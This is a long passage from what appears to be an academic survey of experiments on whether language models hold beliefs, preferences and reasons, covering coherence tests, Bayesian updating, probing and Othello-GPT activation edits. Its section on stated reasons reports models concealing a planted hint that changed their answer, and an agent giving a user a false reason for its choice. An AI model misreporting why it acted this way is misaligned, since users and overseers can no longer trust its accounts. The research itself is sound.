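A model that has learned to imitate people can give one good answer without believing it, but it is harder to give many consistent answers that way. If a doctor believes that a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease, her belief should affect the probability she states, whether she orders a test and whether she would bet on the result. Researchers have therefore asked models about the same case in many ways to see whether one belief could explain all the answers.

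### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicts a model's other answers about that case. An interpretationist would count good predictions of this kind as evidence of belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical domain, each case is the profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the model has to judge whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
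- In Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, the model has to judge one player. The transcripts come from games between language models.
- In the scientific domain, the model reads about a social science experiment and has to judge whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case. One question asked for a probability, two were multiple-choice questions about how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. This produced 500 × 3 × 16 × 9 = 216,000 responses.

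They modelled each yes-or-no decision as

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

z is the hidden number for the case, between 0 and 1, and a is the decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model answers yes, given z. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. α sets how readily the model answers yes to this question, and β sets how strongly its answer depends on its belief. Each question has its own α and β, but all 16 share one z.

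If β is 3 and α is 2.08, the model is equally likely to output yes or no when z is 1/3. It outputs yes 89% of the time when z is 0.5 and 11% of the time when z is 0.2.

Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some restriction like this, any list of answers would pass the test, because the digits of a single number could encode the whole list.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For the rest, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. They measured the predictions with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. For these models, R², the share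 of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, was 60–90%. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference to the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

### Three versions of one decision

Twelve of the 13 decisions come in matched sets of three. In one set, all three versions call for a yes if the probability of disease, p, is above a third:

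- **A stated threshold.** The instructions are to screen the patient if p is at least 33.3%.
- **Unequal costs.** Missing a patient who has the disease costs twice as much as screening one who doesn't. Not screening costs 2p on average and screening costs 1 − p, so screening is better if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.
- **A bet at 2:1.** The bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The average gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive if p > 1/3.

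The table shows how three invented models might answer the threshold, cost and bet versions, in that order:

| Probability the model states | Coherent model | Model that is wary of bets | Incoherent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | No, no, no | No, no, no | Yes, no, yes |
| 40% | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no | No, yes, no |
| 60% | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, no, no |

The wary model turns down a favourable bet at 40%, as a person who dislikes gambling might. We can still predict its answers from one belief if we assume it needs a higher probability to accept a bet. No belief explains the incoherent model's answers, because a higher probability doesn't make it more likely to say yes. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept bets, while in the strongest models such differences largely disappeared.

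They also tested whether the predictions carried over to kinds of question the observer had never seen. They used one α and one β for all three versions and replaced logit(z) with logit(z) − logit(τ), where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. They fitted the formula to two versions and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a version and a domain together. R² stayed at about 0.6 to 0.8 for the most capable models, so someone who had studied such a model's choices only in Werewolf and science could predict fairly well how it would bet on kidney patients. The predictions became much less accurate for weaker models.

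### Sixteen doctors

Predictions can be good even if no single belief produced all the answers. Suppose 16 competent doctors each answer one of the questions about every patient, without consulting one another. Their answers will fit together quite well, because they have all read the same profiles and learned the same medicine. In the main experiment, each of the 16 questions was a separate prompt, so different instances of the model answered them, and their answers might agree for similar reasons.

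Smolin and Wilder studied instances of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 directly. They had the model reason about each of 30 cases five times, without asking it to settle on a probability, and then drew five separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in estimates within a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. For example, one piece of reasoning might lead to estimates near 60% that a player is a werewolf, and another piece from the same transcript to estimates near 30%.

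Answers also generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning still helped with prediction, so the instances share part of their outlook, as doctors from the same medical school might. As with invented citations, one weakness is that an instance can reread what it has written and stay consistent just by continuing the text plausibly. This counts less against the view that the virtual instance is the believer, since the text is part of that instance.

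*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) compares instances of a model by asking the same question several times, using questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, so contradiction between instances on such questions gives little reason to deny that a frontier model as a whole has beliefs. However, models that researchers had trained further on narrow tasks to study a particular trait often took incompatible positions on introspection, AI safety and other topics.

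Coherence alone can't establish belief either. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A ten-line program that calculated kidney risk from a patient's age and weight, and compared it with the required threshold, would pass the matched tests perfectly, but it couldn't do other tasks, such as reading a Werewolf transcript. An interpretationist's case therefore depends on how many subjects a model is coherent about, as well as on how coherent it is.

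### Stated probabilities and choices

Other researchers have found plenty of incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, reported that models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests three of these rules on newer models:

- **Normalisation.** The probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 100%.
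- **Monotonicity.** Rain tomorrow afternoon can't be more likely than rain tomorrow.
- **Extensionality.** Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When the questions came in separate conversations, models frequently broke all three rules, so a bookmaker could have sold them sets of bets that were certain to lose money. The stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. This suggests that we should look for coherent beliefs in individual instances of a model. However, if a model's earlier answer of 60% for rain is still in its context, it needs only subtraction to give 40% for no rain.

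A model can break these rules and still pass Smolin and Wilder's test. For example, its probabilities for rain and no rain could always add up to 110%, and it could still carry an umbrella exactly when its probability for rain was high. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, measured the two kinds of coherence separately. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four medical tasks, asking for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. They then tested two conditions that the stated probability should meet if it is the belief the model acts on.

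The first condition is that a model's stated probability should include everything the model knows that bears on the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses 20 of them with it. If half of those 20 have the disease but only a quarter of the other 80 do, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability left out. GPT-5 (tested with both high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama all failed this condition on all four tasks. Using the model's choice as well as its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

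The second condition is that the choices should shift towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six, the result was compatible with no shift at some point, and in one the model violated the condition. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probability of disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities in subgroups of patients. Models that did well on the two conditions for decisions did not necessarily do well on this check.

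The two studies, both of which Wilder worked on, are compatible, because a single stated probability is an imperfect measure of the belief a model acts on, just as a single exam question is an imperfect measure of what a student knows. When Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all 16 answers, the highly capable models violated the first condition by less than 5% on average, in relative terms.

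In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report results that are harder to reconcile with a single belief. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then showed each model the odds on a prediction market and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. But the bets were not random. The models chose the same side about 90% of the time whether they were told to maximise money or its logarithm, which rewards caution.

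The models saw the market odds only when they bet, so they might have changed their minds. But a model that gives an event 80% and sees a price of 90% should still think the event overpriced if it moves only part of the way towards the market. I suspect that some models bet on whatever they expected to happen, regardless of the price. In this example, they would bet on the event when they should bet against it. Pal and colleagues had first checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that check could not reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. If this explanation is right, the bets did depend on the models' beliefs, but in a way that loses money.

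The studies conflict partly because they count different things as failure. The model in the table that is wary of bets passes Smolin and Wilder's test because they estimate a separate threshold for each kind of question. But Pal and colleagues would count its refusal at 40% as a departure from the best bet. The studies also tested different models, and none of Pal and colleagues' models was as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra.

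Recency doesn't explain everything. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state accurately how unsure they are, but act as if mistakes hardly matter, even when the penalty is severe. A model that explains an invented mineral may therefore be giving an answer it would rate as probably wrong. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, however, did take account of stated consequences when deciding about a patient. Perhaps training has taught models to answer whatever a user asks, and this habit affects the choice between answering and staying silent more than the choice between screening and not screening.

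### Changing a belief in response to evidence

A system that responds to reasons should also revise its probabilities when it learns something new. Bayes' theorem gives the correct revision. Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 10% and says that a certain symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it. When it learns that a patient has the symptom, its probability should rise to

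0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayesian belief revision. Models' results were nearly Bayesian with some ways of taking in evidence, but with others the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task.

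This makes sense if the figures put into the theorem are wrong. If only 10% of people without the disease have the symptom, the right answer is about 47%. A model that jumped to 45% would contradict its own stated figures but be much closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. The result also suggests that the models don't base their judgments only on the figures they state, much as Yamin and colleagues found for stated probabilities and diagnoses.

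Larger models and models that use extended reasoning both seem to follow Bayes' theorem more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any chatbot training, and found that the larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models without extended reasoning diverged substantially from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. With extended reasoning, modern models came close to the correct answer on one of the two tasks, however much evidence they had received. Most of their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

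*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed models through repeated games against opponents. Early on, Llama 3.1 70B changed its probabilities by about the right amount after each round, but later it changed them too little. A person who gets tired or loses track may do the same, so this doesn't prove that the model had no beliefs. But it limits how far ahead we can predict a model's behaviour by assuming that it learns from what happens.

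### Measured preferences

Smolin and Wilder mostly told models what to aim for, so their experiment reveals little about what models want. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had given the models in the prompt. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a habit of choosing the first option would look like indifference.

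They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

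Utilities can describe a model's choices only if its preferences rarely form a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would form cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that they become more coherent as models grow.

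Avoiding circles is not very demanding. A program that always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet would never go round in a circle, and we would not say that it wanted anything. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had another model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. For example, if a model prefers a stranger's partial recovery from an illness to a pet parrot, it should also prefer the stranger's full recovery to the parrot. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models never became less likely to choose an outcome as it improved:

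| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one. That counts against the claim that coherent values simply emerge with scale.

The measure is harsh, because a model fails if it chooses one version 50% of the time and the next, better version 48% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues recognise that such a small dip can fail a model whose choices mostly follow the improvements, so they also measure the overall trend. A model that always picked the first option would get a perfect score on the original measure, because it would choose every version exactly half the time.

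Mazeika and colleagues' formula could account for a model's failures if they were only random variation around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds patterns that such variation can't explain, for example in the choices of the open model gpt-oss-20b in moral dilemmas. It finds that several rankings predict the choices better than one does.

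This could mean that each instance is coherent even though the model as a whole is not. Suppose that a third of instances rank three outcomes x, y, z, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. No instance has circular preferences, but two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so the majority preferences are circular. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly reports that a model's preferences change with the context in which it is deployed. We could explain away any inconsistency this way, so we would need to show that each instance keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation.

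A model also gives up nothing by choosing between outcomes on a list. If it says it would prefer a parrot, we don't know whether it would do anything to get one, whereas a desire is supposed to combine with beliefs to produce action. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in which models judged what a person would pay, rather than stating their own preferences. A person who would pay £30 for a lamp and £50 for a chair should pay £20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. No single set of utilities could faithfully summarise the models' answers, but the incoherence is in how they represent the person's desires rather than in any desires of their own.

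### Stated reasons

Asking a model why it made a choice is the easiest way to look for its reasons, and an experimenter can test its explanation by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question. In a new conversation, the experimenter asks the same question but adds a note that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model answers C. If the model's explanation discusses only the subject of the question, it has left out the note that changed its answer.

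The experimenter has to repeat this many times, because a model may also change its answer by chance. Suppose the model switches to the suggested answer on 60 of 200 questions when hints are added, but switches to the same answers on ten when the experimenter asks again without hints. The hints then account for about 50 of the switches. If the model mentions the hint in 20 of its 60 explanations, it has mentioned it in at most about 40% of the cases where the hint changed its answer. The true share may be lower, since a model can also mention a hint that had no effect.

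A model that conceals a hint has still responded to a reason, since a professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, but it does not give a reliable account of its reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, describe a similar gap between models' choices and their explanations, without planted hints. The models chose as if they prioritised some features of the options over others, but they had only limited ability to say which features drove their decisions. For example, an AI agent that books travel might consistently put price before comfort, yet tell the user that it chose the train for her comfort.

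For an interpretationist, stable priorities are evidence of desires whether or not the model can report them. People, too, are often wrong about why they chose something. A mismatch between a model's priorities and its reports matters more for reflective agency, which requires a system to accept or reject its own attitudes. An agent can hardly reconsider how much priority it gives to price if it doesn't know that it prioritises price at all.

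### Finding its own mistakes

A system that has poor access to the reasons for its answers may also have trouble telling which answers are wrong. To test this without outside feedback, an experimenter could ask the model to review all its answers, so that the request gives no clue about which contain mistakes. Suppose the model first gets 70 of 100 questions right, then corrects ten of its 30 wrong answers and spoils seven of the 70 right ones. Its score rises only from 70 to 73, but it has changed a third of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, so it can to some extent tell them apart. If it had changed the same share of both, the request might simply have made it more likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

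Pal and colleagues used a harsher version of this test, challenging a model's answer with a phrase such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" without giving evidence or the right answer. Most models were somewhat more likely to abandon answers they were less confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than small open models. But the models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended answers they doubted.

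In another experiment, Pal and colleagues offered models a search tool to use when they were unsure of the answer to a trivia question. A system that can anticipate its own errors should search more when its confidence is low. The link between low confidence and searching was only moderate for most models, and it was close to zero for two of the small open models under one measure of confidence.

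*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds, however, that a model's reported confidence depends more on how committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is correct. A model that keeps its most confident answers may therefore be keeping mistakes to which it is strongly committed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* compares models' predictions of success with their actual results. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed at. For example, a model that predicts 90% success on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time, and 80% on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time, is far too confident but still gives the harder tasks lower odds. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Claude models did improve.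 On tasks with many steps, several frontier models became more overconfident as they went along, whereas we would expect them to become less so if they were detecting their mistakes.

Allen's conditions for crediting a system with a concept are that it can tell instances of the concept from other things, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and can get better at it as a result. Current models easily meet the first condition for a great many subjects. These experiments give modest support for the second, because a model whose doubts predict its failures better than chance must have some information about where it goes wrong. But that information might be only that a question looks hard, and expecting to get a question wrong is not the same as detecting an error in the answer.

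The third condition has the least support, and growing overconfidence during long tasks is evidence against it. An experimenter could test it by giving a model 50 similar problems in one conversation without marking its answers. Whenever the model caught its own mistake, she would continue the conversation in two copies. She would leave the mistake and its correction in the first copy, and replace both with an unrelated passage of the same length in the second. If the first copy then made fewer mistakes of that kind than the second, the model would have learned from an error it had found itself.

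## Experiments on the internal states of models

Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. Block's conversation machine would sound like someone who reasons, but it looks up its replies in a table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Maha, who may find her way well or badly with or without a map. To find out whether she uses one, we could look in her bag. If we found a map, we could secretly move a street on it and see whether she took a wrong turn. Researchers can make both kinds of check on a language model, because they can read and overwrite any number it computes.

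### Reading a state and changing it

To read a state, researchers train a probe. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. They run the model on thousands of labelled sentences, record the activations at one layer, and fit a formula that predicts the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives the sentence an 82% chance of being true. The researchers then test the probe on sentences that they didn't use to train it.

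A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained probes to work out from a network's activations which squares of an Othello board held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Even on a network with random weights, the probes got about 74% of the squares right, while always guessing "empty" would have scored 53%. Yet the random network's top-ranked next move was illegal 93% of the time. Its activations depended on the moves in its input, so they carried some information about the board, but the network did not use that information to choose legal moves.

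A powerful probe can also compute information that we then wrongly credit to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an Othello model's activations might preserve only the list of moves so far. A probe that had learned the rules could then work out the board position from those moves, even if the model had no representation of the board.

Changing a model's internal state helps to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds there. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, a probe relies on a number that is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. We run the model on a game in which the square is black, change the 1 to −1, and let the model finish. If it now predicts moves that are legal only if the square is white, it was using that number to keep track of the square. If nothing changes, the model may ignore the number, or it may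 also store the same information elsewhere.

### The Othello experiment

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a player must track the whole board to know which moves are legal.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", without the rules or any information about a board or the colours of discs. After training, the move it ranked as most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Probes could recover the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights.

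Li and colleagues then edited the board that the probe had found:

1. They gave the model a partial game and used the probe to read the board from the activations at the latest move.
2. They chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different colour there.
3. They let the model compute the next layer, where the old colour sometimes returned because that layer also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at each remaining layer.
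4. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

Suppose that black is to move and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because doing so traps the white disc. If we change the white disc to black in the model's representation of the board, black has nothing to trap in that row. Unless another line makes the move legal, a model that relies on this representation should then stop predicting it, even though the list of moves in its input still implies that the disc is white.

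If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's eight most probable moves and counted how many of them were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. They found an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the model's predictions before the edit. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and the model's list must have been perfect for at least 94% of the boards. In another 1,000 cases, they edited the board into one that no legal game could produce. The average fell to 0.06 errors, although the training data can't have included such a board.

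After an edit, Othello-GPT's internal state misrepresents the game it was given, and its output follows the edited state. A false belief affects action in a similar way, as when someone walks to a shop without knowing it has closed. Representationalists ask for this kind of evidence, which no record of conversations could provide. But Othello-GPT has at most something like beliefs about a board. Li and colleagues trained it to predict random legal moves, so nothing in the experiment suggests that it wants to win.

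### Later work on Othello

The original probes were small neural networks, because linear probes never got below a 20% error rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the model.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" is black when black is to move and white when white is to move. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is in a way that a linear formula can't. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached over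 99% accuracy.

The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own just by adding the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, and they could also erase a disc.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues: change one square | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, giving an impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
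| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Probes also work on larger models trained on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models were weaker at predicting two moves ahead.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, a correct list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so the model may use a shortcut. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) similarly reports that edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in games. But when Nanda and colleagues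 edited the board representation late in the game, there were still only 0.112 errors on average, so the representation still affects the output there.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about the board accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in one layer. For example, a neuron might become active when discs along one diagonal make a particular square a legal move. When they switched off the neurons for one such pattern, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. Both figures exclude the middle of the board. The neurons affect the model's moves as the rules predict, but the model evidently has other ways of finding the same moves.

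*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes such findings as evidence that a network can combine a model of the world with brittle rules of thumb. Because of these rules, we can't predict everything the network does from what it represents. They don't make its representation of the board any less real, since human players also use shortcuts.

A model can represent most of the board and still use it inconsistently. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, and their probes recovered over 90% of the squares at the best layer. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later finding by Vafa and colleagues that a model trained on championship games doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same position. Two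 such openings are like two wordings of one sentence, so the model fails a version of the test for sensitivity to meaning. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

### Four conditions for a belief

Othello-GPT's states concern 64 squares, whereas a chatbot's beliefs, if it has any, concern everything it can discuss. Researchers have therefore looked for a general state that separates what a model treats as true from what it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting such a state as a representation of belief:

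- **Accuracy.** On subjects the model has good information about, the state should mostly match the truth.
- **Coherence.** The state should respect logic. If it gives a claim a probability of 90%, it should give the claim's denial about 10%.
- **Uniformity.** The same state should work for every subject, so that the model doesn't need one for cities and another for chemistry.
- **Use.** What the model does should depend on the state.

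Early truth probes often failed the coherence condition. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that did well on ordinary statements did badly on statements with "not" added. This can happen when a probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" registers only that the words often go together. It might then give both that sentence and "Paris is not the capital of France" a 95% chance of being true.

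We could train probes on denials too, but they might still not find belief. A state that tracks what most people would say also changes when we add "not" to a sentence. Most people would agree that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds and reject the denial, so the state would be consistent across the claim and its denial even if the model contained more accurate information.

Newer probes do well on accuracy. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to check which of these were real. A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B distinguished invented items from real ones with an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen invented item a higher score than a randomly chosen real one 87% of the time. Semantic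 entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had an AUC of 0.71.

Obeso and colleagues raised the probe's score to 0.90 by adding small trainable adapters to the model's earlier layers. This is useful for catching mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about the original model because the adapters, like a powerful probe, may compute something that the model didn't.

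The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Probes trained only to flag invented items also detected wrong answers to maths problems, which suggests a fairly general signal. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but those trained on short answers did much worse on long ones. These experiments provide less evidence about coherence, because a name or a date can't be negated. The best evidence of coherence is still behavioural. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number per case predicts 16 different answers. Researchers could look for that number in the activations and change it to see whether all 16 answers shift together.

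Showing that a model uses an internal state requires changing that state and observing the effect. Obeso and colleagues showed that a system can decline to answer when the probe's score is high, but there the surrounding program uses the information, not the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, came closer to showing that models use such a state themselves. They changed activations along a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

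These results support each condition to some extent, but they come from different models and different probes. To count as a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, a single state would have to meet all four conditions.

### Known and unknown names

The internal state that determines whether a model answers a question about a person may contain no information about them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to something recognisable. Some of the features they found were active for names the model had information about, and others for unfamiliar names. Both kinds appeared across several subjects, such as films and athletes. Strengthening the "known" feature made the chat version of a model answer questions about unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown"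 feature made it decline questions about familiar ones.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced a similar mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names suppress these default features, and the model answers "basketball". For Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default features stay active. When the researchers activated the "known" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

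This intervention removed what was preventing the model from answering but added no information about Batkin, so the model made up an answer. The same thing can happen without intervention if a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default of not answering but the model lacks the fact that the user asked for.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) examined what a model has available when it answers a prompt about an invented person. Tuomi gave Phi-2, a small open model, two prompts that differed mainly in the name and date of birth. One began "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the", and the other was about Ludvig von Vogelkirche, an invented person born in 1859. The model continued both confidently, crediting Tesla with the Tesla coil and Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor.

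Tuomi then subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other, and used the model's output step to translate the difference into tokens. Tesla's side gave "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's gave only pieces of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". Vogelkirche's name is longer than Tesla's, which could have distorted the comparison. But when Tuomi used another invented name with the same number of tokens as the real one, he again found only pieces of the name and unrelated fragments.

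The output alone doesn't always reveal the difference. Phi-2 gave the correct height of New Zealand's Mount Cook, 3,724 metres, and gave about 2,800 metres for the fictional Mount Silverhorn. Its uncertainty was similar for both, with entropies of 2.14 and 2.36. Cook's side of the comparison produced words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn's produced only numbers that could be heights.

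On this evidence, Phi-2's hallucinated claim about the motor is probably not about any particular inventor. The model seems to have had no information about Vogelkirche beyond his name before it credited him with a motor. Le Verrier, by contrast, had already worked out where Vulcan should be when he wrote about it, and his thoughts about the planet guided his search.

The model might still have had a state directed at some inventor without being directed at a particular one, as Crane can want a glass of Burgundy without wanting any specific glass. Tuomi's method could not detect such a state, because both prompts are about an inventor born in the 1850s and the subtraction removes whatever they share. The method also misses anything that the output step doesn't turn into recognisable tokens. Tuomi chose the pairs by hand, studied them in one model of 2.7 billion weights, and did not change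 the model's internal states to test their effects.

Tests with newly invented names also provide little evidence about familiar fictions. A model with plenty of information about Sherlock Holmes should have much more to draw on than pieces of his name. And once Phi-2 has written that Vogelkirche invented a motor, that claim is in its context, so its later states could be about him as the supposed inventor. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison a few sentences later.

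### Disowning a word

People sometimes notice that they have said something they didn't mean to say. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness* (2025) tests for something similar in Claude models. The researchers write an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation about something else. When they ask the model whether it meant to say the word, it usually answers that the word was an accident.

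They then repeat the conversation, but before the word appears, they add the pattern of activations that normally goes with "bread". The model is then more likely to accept the word as its own, and it may make up a reason for having said it.

The text is the same both times, so rereading it can't alone explain why the model's answer changes. This makes the result better evidence than an apology in an ordinary chat. The answer seems to depend partly on comparing the word with what the model's activations had prepared it to say.

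The ability is unreliable, however. In a related experiment, the researchers inserted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even at the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

A deflationary explanation is also possible, in which the model disowns words that it scored as unlikely, without representing itself as having intentions. It already had to compute how likely "bread" was in order to predict the next token. Adding the "bread" pattern would raise that score, so the model would no longer have a reason to disown the word. This could still be a simple form of self-monitoring, but it checks whether the model was likely to produce a word, not whether what it said is true. If a model confidently wrote that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, the same check would not detect the error.

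### Internal signs of a mistake

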